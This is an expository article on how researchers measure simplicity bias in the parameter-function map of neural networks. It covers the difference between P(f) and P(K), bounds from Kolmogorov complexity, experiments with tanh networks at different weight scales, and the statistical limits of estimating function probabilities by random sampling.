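# Measuring simplicity bias in neural networks when the function space cannot be enumerated

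## Parameters, functions and why they cannot be listed

An artificial neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. It passes an input, such as the pixel values of an image, through layers of simple units that each add up weighted signals, and produces an output, such as a label. Training changes the weights in small steps until the outputs match a set of examples, but the network computes some function from inputs to outputs at every setting of its weights, trained or not. Simplicity bias is the tendency of individual simple functions to turn up more often than individual complex ones when the weights are random. Researchers measure it because it may help explain why large networks usually give correct answers on examples outside their training data. Measuring it is difficult because a network of any practical size can compute far more functions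 than anyone could list.

The parameter-function map assigns to each setting of a network's weights the function the network computes with them. The term comes from *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018), which prompted most of the later measurements. Training changes the weights, but the network's performance depends on the function they produce.

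### A network small enough to list

A network with two binary inputs and one binary output can receive only four input combinations: 00, 01, 10 and 11. A function assigns a 0 or a 1 to each of them, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 functions. Each function can be written as a string of its four outputs, in that order. The string 0000 is the function that always outputs 0, 0111 is OR, and 0110 is "exclusive or" (XOR), which outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1.

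Two hidden units are enough to compute all sixteen functions. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019) proves a general result that implies this for networks of ReLU units, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. For XOR, the first hidden unit can compute x₁ − x₂ and the second x₂ − x₁. The output unit then adds their outputs, subtracts 0.5, and outputs 1 if the total is positive. Subtracting 0.4 or 0.9 instead would give the same function. A continuum of weight settings therefore maps to only sixteen functions, which need not get equal shares of it.

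The prior over functions, P(f), records those shares. It is the probability that randomly drawn weights produce the particular function f. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, write it as an integral:

P(f) = ∫ 1[N(θ) = f] p(θ) dθ

Here θ is a complete setting of the weights, N(θ) is the function the network computes with those weights, and p(θ) is the distribution from which the experimenter draws them. The bracketed term is 1 when the network computes f and 0 otherwise, so the integral is the total probability of the settings that give f. "Prior" is the Bayesian term for a probability fixed before any data are observed.

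For an even smaller network, the integral is easy to do by hand. Removing the hidden units and the threshold terms leaves a perceptron with two weights, w₁ and w₂, that outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive. If both weights are drawn independently from the same bell curve centred on zero, their signs and relative sizes determine which function the perceptron computes.

| Weights | Outputs on 00, 01, 10, 11 | P(f) |
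|---|---|---|
| both negative | 0000 | 1/4 |
| both positive | 0111 | 1/4 |
| w₁ positive, w₂ negative, w₁ larger in size | 0011 | 1/8 |
| w₁ positive, w₂ negative, w₂ larger in size | 0010 | 1/8 |
| w₁ negative, w₂ positive, w₂ larger in size | 0101 | 1/8 |
| w₁ negative, w₂ positive, w₁ larger in size | 0100 | 1/8 |

In a plot of w₁ against w₂, each of the six functions that two weights can produce occupies a wedge, and P(f) is the wedge's angle divided by 360 degrees. The other ten functions, including XOR, have probability zero because no choice of the two weights produces them. Under the uniform baseline, all sixteen functions are equally likely, so each has probability 1/16.

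At this size the inequality has little to do with simplicity. OR comes up twice as often as 0011, even though 0011 just copies the first input. The pattern becomes striking only with more inputs. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues prove that for a perceptron of this kind with n inputs, the number of 1s in the output string is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 2^n − 1. Each of these counts therefore has probability 2^−n. Only one function has no 1s, so it has that whole probability, while the many functions with a given middling number of 1s share the same total. With seven inputs, the all-zero function has probability 1/128, compared with about 3 × 10^−39 under the uniform baseline over all seven-input functions.

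### How the list grows

There are 2^n possible combinations of values for n binary inputs. A function can assign 0 or 1 to each combination independently, so there are 2^(2^n) functions. Each additional input squares the number of functions. Three inputs give 256 functions, four give 65,536 and five give about 4.3 billion. A computer that checked a billion functions a second would take about four seconds to check every function of five inputs and nearly 600 years for six. Seven inputs give 2^128 functions, or about 3.4 × 10^38.

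Some networks cannot compute every function in the space. A perceptron with a threshold term can compute at most 2^(n²) functions of n inputs, which for seven inputs is about 5.6 × 10^14, a tiny fraction of the total. A network with one hidden layer of 64 ReLU units can compute all the seven-input functions. Valle Pérez and colleagues studied a seven-input network with two hidden layers of 40 units each, about 2,000 parameters in all, and checked that it could express almost every function. They estimated P(f) by drawing weights at random and counting how often each function appeared, using up to 10^10 draws. Even if every draw had produced a different function, the sample would have included fewer than one in 10^28 of all possible functions.

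With images, even the inputs are too numerous to list. The standard test collection CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks, but the number of possible pictures of that size is far larger. Researchers therefore fix a finite set of images and identify a function with the labels it assigns to them. With C classes and T images, there are C^T possible labellings. Ten images and two classes give 1,024, which is few enough to list. Valle Pérez and colleagues used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images in one experiment, which gives 2^1000 labellings, or roughly 10^301, even with only two classes.

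Under this definition, two networks that agree on the chosen images count as the same function, however much they disagree on other images, so any value of P(f) for an image classifier depends on which images were chosen. This restriction matters less than it might seem for questions about generalisation. Mingard, Rees and colleagues use the training and test images together as the list. Functions that label every training image correctly can then differ only on the test images, so there are C^T candidate functions, where T now counts only the test images.

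### Why almost all functions are complex

Testing whether the frequent functions are simple requires a definition of "simple". The theoretical standard is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that outputs an object and then stops. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, give the example of a string of 10,000 ones. A one-line loop prints it, and the part of the program that varies with the string's length is mostly the number 10,000, which takes about 14 bits to write. The shortest program for a string without any pattern contains the whole string and prints it. The measure also applies to functions on binary inputs because each is already a string of outputs, 128 digits long in the seven-input case.

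Most strings are patternless, which can be proved by counting. There are 16 binary strings of length four but only 15 shorter ones (one empty, two of length one, four of length two, eight of length three). A program is itself a binary string and outputs at most one result, so at least one of the 16 has no shorter description. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the general version. There are 2^n strings of length n and only 2^(n−c) − 1 programs shorter than n − c bits, so at least 2^n − 2^(n−c) + 1 of the strings have no program that short.

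By this argument, fewer than one in a thousand seven-input functions can be compressed by more than 10 of their 128 bits, and fewer than one in a million by more than 20. At most one in 1.8 × 10^19 has a description less than half the full length. A function picked uniformly at random from the complete list would effectively never be simple. Because complex functions so outnumber simple ones, P(f) must be distinguished from P(K), the probability that random weights produce some function of complexity K. P(K) depends on how many functions have that complexity as well as on how probable each of them is.

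One difficulty with the definition is that the length of a program depends on the programming language. Grünwald and Vitányi explain that changing the language alters the complexity of every string by at most a fixed constant, since one can always prefix a program with a translator. This constant hardly matters for very long strings, but it can matter a great deal for a string of 128 digits, because the translator may well be longer than the string. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) argue in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that a function with a short description in one code may need a long one in another, so no fact about which individual functions are simple holds under every encoding. The counting argument is unaffected, because it works for any code in which each description picks out one string. Most functions are therefore complex in any language, though which few are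 simple depends on the language.

The other difficulty is that no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every string. If one could, a second program could use it to search through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity exceeds a million bits. The second program would need only a fixed set of instructions and about 40 bits to state the number one million. If the instructions are too long, a larger number works, because the bits needed to state a number grow far more slowly than the number itself. The second program would then be shorter than the complexity of the string it prints, which is impossible because a string's complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Experimenters therefore use computable proxies, such as the length of a compressed file. *Solomonoff induction* (2026), which discusses the neural-network experiments from a philosophical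 perspective, concludes that even if Kolmogorov complexity were an objective standard of simplicity, any predictor we can actually run must rely on a computable measure of description length instead.

### The puzzle behind the measurements

Interest in P(f) grew out of an experiment on memorisation. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10 twice, once with the true labels and once with random labels. A version of the Inception network with about 1.65 million parameters reached 100% accuracy on the training images both times. Its test accuracy was about 86% after training on the true labels and 9.8% after training on the random ones, roughly the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. Neither run used weight decay or data augmentation, two common ways to reduce overfitting,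 so these cannot explain the difference.

Classical learning theory explains good test performance by limits on the functions a method can produce. If the class of functions is limited, one that fits the training data will probably do about as well on new data. Training on random labels produced networks that fit those labels, so the set of functions that training can reach is not small. As Sterkenburg and colleagues set out, the classical explanation therefore fails even when it is applied only to the functions training can reach, rather than to all the functions the network can express.

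Suppose a network with seven binary inputs trains on 64 of the 128 possible input combinations and gets them all right. Then 2^64 Boolean functions, about 1.8 × 10^19, fit the training data perfectly and differ only on the other 64 combinations. Mingard, Rees and colleagues point out that a learner that picked among these functions at random would do no better than coin-tossing on those combinations. Trained networks often do much better when the target function is simple, so something must favour some of the fitting functions over the rest. A strongly unequal P(f) is one possible explanation.

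*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues that the situation is not puzzling. It reproduces the same kind of harmless perfect fit with simple linear models and holds that a very flexible set of functions causes no trouble as long as the method has a soft preference for some of them. This makes the situation much less paradoxical, but it makes measurement more pressing, because nobody specifies a neural network's preference in advance. The preference arises from the architecture and the distribution of the weights, so it has to be measured. Finding a preference for simplicity would still not complete the explanation. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that no theorem connects the simplicity of an individual function to good generalisation. A bias towards simple functions helps only where the functions to be learned are also simple, and Valle Pérez and colleagues base that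 further assumption on an expectation that real-world data have structure.

### Random networks, trained networks and regions of weight space

The idea of surveying all the settings of a network predates the present debate. *Learning and Generalization in Layered Neural Networks* (1990) explored all possible connection strengths of a fixed network to find the probability distribution over the mappings it can realise. *Exhaustive Learning* (Schwartz, Samalam and colleagues, 1990) did this numerically for small networks with binary weights. It found that the average success of learning at each training set size depends only on how generalisation ability is distributed across all the networks before learning begins. In 2018, Valle Pérez and colleagues added the question of complexity and methods for networks far too large to survey exhaustively.

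Later work has measured three different things, which the two-weight perceptron can illustrate. The first is the behaviour of random networks, measured by drawing weights without using any data and recording the function each network computes. This gives P(f), the last column of the table above.

Suppose a network is trained on a single example, in which input 11 has label 1. Three functions in the table fit it: 0011, 0101 and 0111. If we draw random weights and discard every draw that doesn't fit the example, these functions remain in the proportions 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, which is the posterior over functions under random sampling. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, instead starts from one random setting of the weights and corrects it step by step, so it might reach the three functions in quite different proportions. Valle Pérez and colleagues informally assumed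 that SGD samples the settings with zero training error close to uniformly, and said that this needed testing.

Other work measures regions of weight space directly. If OR is the true function, the settings that fit the single example fill half the plane, and those that also get every other input right fill a quarter of it, so half of the settings that fit the example generalise perfectly. Nobody can draw these regions for a large network, but their sizes affect how hard it is to find a good solution. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) notes that when simple functions have comparatively large prior probability and the target is simple, randomly drawn weights may fit the training set after only a few trials.

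## Why a bias towards simple functions need not yield simple functions

In a network with random weights, each simple function can be more probable than each complex function even if a random draw will probably not give a simple function, because complex functions are so much more numerous. The first property concerns P(f) and the second concerns P(K), and the two are easy to confuse. Similarly, if one person in a raffle holds a thousand tickets and a million others hold one each, that person is a thousand times likelier to win than anyone else but still has only about one chance in a thousand.

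Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018) warned in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs* that a simple output can be exponentially more likely than a complex one without simple outputs being more likely as a group. This warning applies to the mathematics that the network studies later borrowed.

Only two seven-input functions are constant (all 0s or all 1s), while about 2.4 × 10^37 are balanced, with sixty-four 0s and sixty-four 1s. Even if each constant function were 10^30 times more likely than each balanced one, random weights would still produce balanced functions about ten million times as often as constant ones.

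P(K) is the number of functions at complexity level K multiplied by their average probability. As K rises, the number of functions increases and, in a biased network, their average probability decreases. Whether P(K) rises or falls depends on which changes faster, and we can't work that out just from knowing that simple functions have higher individual probabilities.

### A worked model

Suppose complexity takes whole-number values from 0 to 100, that 2^K functions have complexity K, and that each of these has a probability proportional to 2^(−aK). The number a sets the strength of the bias. Multiplying the count by the individual probability gives

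P(K) ∝ 2^K × 2^(−aK) = 2^((1−a)K)

| a | Simplest function against one of the most complex | Draws in the ten simplest levels | Draws in the ten most complex levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (uniform baseline) | equally likely | 4 × 10^−26 % | 99.9% |
| 0.8 | 2^80 (about 10^24) times likelier | 0.00025% | 75% |
| 1 | 2^100 (about 10^30) times likelier | 10% | 10% |
| 1.2 | 2^120 (about 10^36) times likelier | 75% | 0.00025% |

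At a = 0.8, P(f) is very strongly biased towards simple functions. The simplest function is about 3 × 10^23 times likelier than under the uniform baseline, yet it comes up only once in about eight million draws. Each of the most complex functions has roughly a quarter of its baseline probability, but there are so many of them that they still dominate.

At a = 1 the two changes cancel and P(K) is flat. A flat P(K) still reflects a strong preference for simple functions relative to the uniform baseline. About half of all draws fall in the lower half of the range (K of 50 or less), compared with about one in 10^15 under that baseline.

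The outcome is sensitive to a. At 0.9, half the draws land in the ten most complex levels. At 0.99, the top level is only twice as probable as the bottom one, a difference that would be hard to see on a logarithmic plot. Mingard, Rees and colleagues raise the same possibility for real networks, saying that if the exponent were slightly below 1, the growth in the number of functions would become much harder to overcome.

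A published rule of thumb gives almost the same threshold. According to *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022), simplicity bias requires strong bias, and the ratio of the largest to the smallest probability should typically exceed the number of possible outputs. The model has about 2^101 functions, so it meets that condition only when a is at least slightly more than 1. At a = 0.8 the ratio is about two million times too small, even though every simple function is still likelier than every complex one.

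### Where the bound on P(f) comes from

The expectation that P(f) falls exponentially with complexity comes from a thought experiment about random typing, which Louis (2025) describes in *Inductive bias and feature-learning, two challenges understanding DNNs*. A monkey at a typewriter with 27 keys needs about 27^28 keystrokes to produce one particular 28-character line of *Hamlet*, and any other line of that length is just as hard to produce. If the monkey types into a computer language instead, it can produce a hundred digits of 010101… by typing "print 01 50 times". Outputs with a pattern have short programs, and random typing produces short programs more often than long ones.

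Leonid Levin's coding theorem of 1974 makes this precise for a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program. If the computer reads random bits, a particular program of L bits comes up with probability 2^(−L). The shortest program for an output x has K(x) bits, where K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity, so the probability of getting x is at least 2^(−K(x)). Levin proved that all the longer programs for x can raise this by no more than a constant factor:

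2^(−K(x)) ≤ P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x)+c)

Because the constant c is the same for every output, simple outputs on a universal computer must be likely and complex ones unlikely.

The parameter-function map always finishes its calculation and cannot run arbitrary programs, so it is not a universal computer. Dingle and colleagues therefore derived a weaker result for computable maps. A program can run such a map on every possible input, count how often each output appears, and assign shorter codewords to more common outputs. A standard coding method gives an output of probability P(x) a codeword of about 1 − log₂P(x) bits, so an output that appears once in 1,024 trials gets about 11 bits. Anyone who has the map can repeat the count and decode the codeword, so the codeword describes x. The shortest description of x is therefore no longer than the codeword plus the fixed length of the instructions. Rearranging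 gives P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x)+c), where K(x) is here the complexity of x for someone who already has the map.

This reasoning works in only one direction. A common output must have a short description, because one can be constructed from the map's own tally of outputs. But an output with a short description can still be rare, because the map may be unable to imitate the program that generates it. The lower bound in Levin's theorem therefore has no counterpart here.

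To use the result, Dingle and colleagues replaced Kolmogorov complexity with a score that a computer can calculate. In the notation of Valle Pérez and colleagues, who first applied it to neural networks, the bound is

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f)+b)

where K(f) is now the computable score, and a and b depend on the network but not on the function. Dingle and colleagues present this last step as a working assumption rather than a theorem. Their support for it is empirical: the bound described the folding of RNA molecules, a model of the daily biological clock and a model of financial trading, among other systems. They also give a way to estimate a without fitting it to data, by dividing the base-2 logarithm of the number of outputs by the highest complexity score. With that value, and b near zero, the bound falls to the average probability at the top of the range.

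### When the bound applies

The most important condition is that the map itself be simple, meaning that it takes few bits to describe compared with a typical output. A complicated map could have any pattern built into it. There must also be many more inputs than outputs, or the outputs could not differ much in probability, and there must be many outputs, to avoid the irregularities of small systems. The map must be nonlinear, and it must not produce many outputs like the digits of π, which a short program can generate but which a compression method scores as random.

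Dingle and colleagues built a map that breaks the first condition. They filled a 32 by 32 table with random entries of −1 and +1, multiplied it by a string of 32 binary digits, and turned each of the 32 results into a 0 or a 1 according to its sign. The map was strongly biased, with more than half of the inputs mapping to fewer than 0.1% of the outputs. But the likely outputs were no simpler than the others, because the outputs mostly reflected the random numbers in the table. When they instead made each row a copy of the one above, shifted by one place, simplicity bias appeared, but only if the first row was simple.

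Although this random table resembles a layer of a neural network, it does not count against applying the bound to networks, because its random numbers are a fixed part of the map. In the parameter-function map, as *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) explains, the weights are the input and the whole function is the output. The architecture stays fixed, and a few lines of code can describe it however many weights it has. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that the other conditions also hold, since a continuum of weight settings gives each function and the number of functions is vast.

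### What an upper bound leaves open

Even where all the conditions hold, the bound does not prove that a network is biased, because the uniform baseline satisfies it too. Under that baseline, every seven-input function has probability 2^(−128). A program can always print a function's 128 outputs directly, so no seven-input function has a Kolmogorov complexity much above 128 bits, and the bound never falls much below 2^(−128). For simple functions the bound is very loose, and it would allow the all-zero function a probability close to 1. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* states the conclusion as a conditional: if the map is biased, the bias will follow the bound.

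The bound constrains P(K) even less. At most 2^K functions have a shortest description of exactly K bits. If each has a probability of at most 2^(−K+c), their total probability is at most 2^K × 2^(−K+c) = 2^c for every K. This is no restriction, because a probability can never exceed 1. The coding-theorem argument is therefore compatible with a P(K) that rises, falls or stays flat.

Evidence that networks are biased has to come from somewhere else. Valle Pérez and colleagues obtained it by sampling, and Mingard, Skalse and colleagues proved it for the perceptron without a threshold term, with their theorem on the number of 1s. With seven inputs, the all-zero function has a probability of 1/128, while the seven functions with a single 1 that this perceptron can produce share a total probability of 1/128, an average of 1/896 each. The distribution is exactly uniform over the number of 1s, but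 the probabilities of individual functions inside the groups differ greatly.

The bound limits a function's probability only from above, so some simple functions can be rare. *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (2022) treats an abundance of simple but rare outputs as a signature of simplicity bias that distinguishes it from Levin's theorem. Mingard, Rees and colleagues found an example with five inputs, the function whose output string is 1001 repeated eight times. It outputs 1 when the last two inputs agree and ignores the other three. This rule is very simple, but it did not appear in 10^8 draws. Its absence shows that it is far rarer than the bound would allow, but not that it is rarer than under the uniform baseline, which would also be unlikely to produce it in that many draws.

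The claim that *every* simple function is likelier than every complex one is too strong for real networks, so simplicity bias has to mean a tendency. The exceptions take up little of the total probability. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2019) found that the further an output's probability lies below the bound, the simpler the inputs that produce it. Most inputs are complex, so few of them produce such outputs. A random draw will therefore usually give a function near the bound, even though most functions are not near it. Mingard, Rees and colleagues point out that this argument assumes discrete inputs, and that applying it to continuous weights means first rounding them to a grid.

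### Changing the strength of the bias

Testing whether the strength of the bias matters requires a network in which that strength can be varied. This is hard with ReLU units, because P(f) barely changes with the size of the random weights. Mingard, Rees and colleagues instead used tanh units, which pass their weighted sum through an S-shaped curve that flattens out at −1 and +1.

Their network had seven binary inputs, ten hidden layers of 40 units and one output. They drew the weights from a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation equal to the weight scale divided by the square root of the layer's width, so that larger layers do not produce larger signals. They varied the weight scale from 1 to 8. At each scale they drew 10^8 sets of weights, recorded each resulting function's 128 outputs as a string, and scored the string by Lempel-Ziv (LZ) complexity, which counts the distinct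 patterns found while reading it. They also scored 10^8 strings drawn uniformly at random as a baseline.

At weight scale 1, P(K) was nearly flat, with random weights giving functions of low, medium and high LZ complexity at broadly similar rates. The network's P(f) at this scale was very close to that of a ReLU network, so the flat result is not specific to tanh units. At scale 8, P(K) rose steeply, and almost every draw gave a complex function. Adding layers at large weight scales made the rise steeper.

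The scale-8 network is still strongly biased towards simple functions in the sense of P(f). Mingard, Rees and colleagues estimate that its simplest functions are about 10^25 times more likely than the average function. The average probability is 2^(−128), so each of the two constant functions has a probability of about 3 × 10^−14, and one or the other would appear roughly once in 17 trillion draws. The simplest functions therefore have an advantage of about 2^83 in a space of 2^128 functions. As in the model with a = 0.8, each simple function has a large advantage, but it is too small to offset the number of complex functions.

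The figure of 10^25 is an extrapolation. No function appeared twice in 10^8 draws at scale 8, so the researchers could not estimate P(f) from how often each function appeared. Instead, they extended the measured P(K) down to the simplest functions along a straight line on a logarithmic plot, then divided by an estimate of how many functions have each score. The exponent could easily be off by a few units. The direction of the result is more certain, because the researchers repeated the experiment with five inputs, where there are only 4.3 billion functions and the uniform baseline can be calculated exactly. P(K) again rose exponentially, and the scale-8 network produced the constant functions within 10^8 draws, whereas uniform sampling had less than a 5% chance of producing either.

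With four inputs there are 65,536 possible functions, so each has a probability of about 1.5 × 10^−5 under the uniform baseline. The sample was large enough to show that some functions had probabilities far below this at scale 1. Probabilities must add up to 1, so a network that produces some functions more often than the baseline must produce others less often.

### Why full chaos gives the uniform baseline

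The change between scale 1 and scale 8 reflects a transition in how signals travel through deep tanh networks. In the ordered regime, the signals from two different inputs become more alike from layer to layer, and their correlation over random draws of the weights approaches 1. When the weights are large, the tanh units saturate, and a small difference between inputs can push a unit from one extreme to the other. Differences then grow with depth, and the network is in the chaotic regime. In very wide networks without threshold terms, the border between the regimes is at a weight scale of 1. With the small threshold terms used in the sampling experiment, the scale-1 network was slightly on the ordered side and all the others were chaotic.

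Mingard, Rees and colleagues prove that at the chaotic extreme, every labelling of the 128 inputs becomes equally likely. In an infinitely wide network with random weights, the raw outputs on these inputs follow a joint normal distribution centred on zero. As the number of layers grows without limit, the correlation between the outputs for each pair of inputs converges to a value that depends on the scales of the weights and threshold terms. As the weight scale then grows without limit, that value goes to zero. Jointly normal variables with no correlation are independent, so each output is positive or negative with equal chance, whatever the others are. Any particular set of 128 labels therefore has probability 2^(−128), which is the uniform baseline.

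In the opposite limit the correlations all go to 1. Every input then gets the same raw output and the same label, so the network can only produce the two constant functions. Real networks lie between these extremes. As long as some correlation remains, the outputs tend to agree, and functions with mostly 0s or mostly 1s are more likely than if each label were chosen by a coin toss. This helps explain why a network with ten layers of 40 units keeps a large bias in P(f) at scale 8. Mingard, Rees and colleagues say that how fast the bias disappears as a network moves further into the chaotic regime is still an open problem.

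Reducing the scale below 1 has little effect. For scales of 0.5, 0.1 and close to zero, without threshold terms, the researchers found very similar P(K) curves, with slightly less bias than at scale 1. Small signals stay on the nearly straight part of the tanh curve, so the whole network behaves much like a single perceptron. The researchers did not find a way to make the bias much stronger than at scale 1, so none of these experiments corresponds to the a = 1.2 row of the worked model.

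### Does the bias "exactly" cancel the growth?

The abstract of the 2025 article says that the bias "exactly counteracts" the exponential growth in the number of functions. An earlier version, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), called the bias "strong enough to counteract" it. The earlier wording would also cover a P(K) that falls with complexity, while "exactly" means a flat one. The body of the 2025 article describes the measured P(K) at scale 1 as "nearly flat", which is a fairer account of the plots.

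They explain the flatness by saying that P(f) falls roughly as 2^(−K) while the number of functions grows as 2^K. That cannot be literally true if K is the LZ score. For strings of 128 digits, the two constant functions score 7, and the highest score among the 10^8 uniformly drawn strings was 179. If the number of functions doubled with every unit between those scores, it would grow by a factor of 2^172, but there are only 2^128 functions. The number must therefore grow more slowly than 2^K on the LZ scale, and P(f) must also fall more slowly than 2^(−K) if the two are to cancel. Dingle and colleagues' formula for a, the coefficient of K in the exponent, gives about 128/179, or 0.7. The authors acknowledge that their measure stretches the top of the range compared with an ideal measure.

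Whether P(K) is flat depends on the scale used to measure complexity, but P(f) does not. In the worked model with a = 1, suppose we replace K with K²/100, which also runs from 0 to 100 and puts the functions in the same order. Each function keeps its probability, but about half the draws now score 25 or less, so the distribution of scores is weighted towards simplicity instead of flat.

The order of the inputs matters too. Mingard, Rees and colleagues list them in ascending binary order, and note that a much more complicated order would lead to very different distributions P(K). They regard the simple order as the right choice because a complicated one would itself take extra bits to describe. That is reasonable, but the measured curve still depends on how the functions are written down.

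The researchers also calculated P(K) with two other scores, the balance of 0s and 1s and the size of a logical formula for the function. The distributions differed in detail, but with all three scores the chaotic network was much closer to uniform sampling than the scale-1 network was. This is good evidence that ordinary weight scales shift P(K) far from the uniform baseline and that large ones shift it most of the way back. The evidence that ordinary scales make P(K) exactly flat is weaker.

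Better support for something close to exact cancellation comes from a plot that uses no complexity score at all. Valle Pérez and colleagues ranked the functions in their samples from most to least frequent and found that the probability of the function at rank r closely followed Zipf's law:

P(r) = 1 / (r ln N)

Here N is the number of possible functions, 2^128, and ln is the natural logarithm. The curve has no adjustable constants. It gives the most frequent function a probability of about 1.1%, the second half as much and the third a third as much. The probabilities over any stretch in which the rank doubles add up to about 1/128, whether the stretch runs from rank 1,000 to 2,000 or from a million to two million. If we divide the ranks into levels, with the first function at level 0, the next two at level 1 and 2^K functions at each level K, then each level beyond the first few has a total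 probability close to 1/128. This is the worked model at a = 1, with a function's place in the ranking as its complexity.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues found that the scale-1 tanh network follows the same curve and that networks with larger weight scales depart from it. The agreement covers only the ranks that sampling can reach, fewer than 10 of the 38 orders of magnitude in the full list, and the rest is extrapolation. Ranking also counts a function as simple if the network is likely to produce it. It can show that probability is spread evenly over the doublings, but a separate score is needed to show that the top-ranked functions are simple in any other sense.

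The perceptron's exactly flat distribution over the number of 1s does not hold for neural networks in general. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues proved that, in the limit of infinite width, each additional ReLU layer strengthens the bias towards functions with mostly 0s or mostly 1s. In their experiments, adding a threshold term to the perceptron also strengthened this bias.

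## What random sampling can and cannot estimate

The sampling experiments on seven-input networks all follow the same procedure. Valle Pérez and colleagues used it in 2018 with ReLU units, and Mingard, Rees and colleagues used it later with tanh units.

1. Choose an architecture, a distribution for the weights and an order for the inputs. For seven binary inputs, the order runs from 0000000 to 1111111.
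2. Draw one complete set of weights at random.
3. Run the network on all 128 inputs, writing 1 where the raw output is above zero and 0 elsewhere. The resulting string of 128 digits identifies the function.
4. Add one to the tally for that string and compute its complexity score.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are N draws.

The estimate of P(f) is the number of draws that produced f divided by N. The estimate of P(K) is the number of draws with score K divided by N, usually plotted as a histogram. Both come from the same draws, but the estimate of P(K) is far more reliable.

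### Functions that appear only once

With N draws, the smallest non-zero estimate of P(f) is 1/N. Suppose a function has a true probability of 10^−12 and the sample has 10^8 draws. In about 9,999 out of 10,000 such samples, the function never appears, so its estimate is zero. In the remaining one, it appears once, and its estimate is 10^−8, ten thousand times too high. The estimate is correct on average over all the samples, but a plot can only include functions that appeared, so it includes a very rare function only when its estimate is much too high.

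Valle Pérez and colleagues plotted estimated probability against LZ complexity for samples of 10^6, 10^7 and 10^8 draws from their ReLU network. A function that appears once in N draws gets an estimated probability of 1/N, so the bottom edge of the plot moves down by a factor of ten with each larger sample. The estimates along that edge are too high, so the researchers usually leave those functions out of their plots.

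### How much of the probability a sample reaches

We can use the Zipf curve that fits this network's sample to estimate how much a plot of P(f) leaves out. For seven inputs, ln(2^128) is 88.7, so the function at rank r has probability 1/(88.7 r) under this curve. In 10^8 draws, we should expect about 1.1 million hits for the top function, 113 for the one at rank 10,000 and one for the function at rank 1.1 million. The probabilities from rank 1 to rank R sum to approximately (ln R + 0.58)/88.7.

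| Draws | Lowest rank with one expected hit | Share of probability down to that rank |
|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 11,000 | 11% |
| 10^7 | 113,000 | 14% |
| 10^8 | 1.1 million | 16% |
| 10^10 | 113 million | 22% |
| 10^21 | 1.1 × 10^19 | 50% |

A sample of 10^8 draws is enough to estimate the individual probabilities of roughly the million most probable functions, which together hold about 16% of the probability. The other 84% lies in functions too rare to estimate one by one. That total follows from the sampled functions alone, because all the probabilities must add up to 1, but estimating how it is divided among the remaining functions requires extrapolation.

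If the curve continues to the end of the list, the typical function that appears once in 10^8 draws would have a rank near 10^22, and its estimate would be about 10^16 times too high. Estimates for functions with more hits are much less distorted. On average, functions seen twice have an expected count of one, and those seen ten times have an expected count of nine.

A single hit gives almost no information about that function, but the number of single hits can be used to estimate the total probability of all the functions that were never drawn. The Good-Turing estimate of this probability is the fraction of draws whose result appears exactly once. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) applies the same estimate to facts that appear once in training data. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that its mean squared error is at most about 0.62/N for any distribution,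 where N is the number of draws. With 10^8 draws, the typical error is less than 0.01 percentage points. If the Zipf curve is right, about 84 million of the 10^8 draws should be single hits, so counting them would test the 84% figure without using the curve.

For tanh networks with ten layers and weight scales of 4 or 8, Mingard and colleagues found no function more than once in 10^8 draws, so the Good-Turing estimate of the missing probability is 100%. Those draws contain about 5 × 10^15 pairs. If two random draws gave the same function with probability 10^−15, we should expect about five matches. There were none, so the true probability is probably lower. Under the uniform baseline it would be 3 × 10^−39, and the sample can't show where between these two values the true probability lies.

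Larger samples help very little, since ten times as many draws add only 2.6 percentage points to the share in the table. Reaching half the probability would take about 10^21 draws, or roughly 30 million years at a million networks a second. An event of probability p takes 1/p draws on average to appear, and *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* uses this relation to estimate how long random weights take to fit a training set. To find the probability of one particular rare labelling, researchers use a Gaussian-process approximation instead of sampling.

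Random sampling can reliably detect complex functions that have a high probability, if any exist. A function with a probability of 10^−6 should appear about 100 times in 10^8 draws, and the chance of missing it is about 10^−43. Valle Pérez and colleagues found no function with both a high probability and a high LZ complexity, and a larger sample would not change that result. The evidence about simple functions with low probability is weaker, because a sample misses them.

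### Why grouping rescues the estimate

Sampling can estimate P(K) accurately even when it cannot usefully estimate the probability of any single function in the group. Suppose 1% of the probability lies in one complexity bin (a narrow range of scores). Of 20,000 draws, about 200 will land in the bin, with a standard deviation of √(20,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 14. The estimate is then 1%, give or take 0.07 percentage points. This error does not depend on how many functions are in the bin, so the estimate is just as accurate if the 200 draws are all different functions as if they are all the same one.

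A modest random sample can be useful even for an image classifier. Mingard and colleagues used 20,000 draws to estimate P(K) for networks labelling 1,000 images of handwritten digits, although the sample could include only a tiny fraction of the possible labellings. The estimates are less precise for rare bins. A bin with a probability of 0.01% would get two hits on average, and about one in seven samples of this size would miss it completely.

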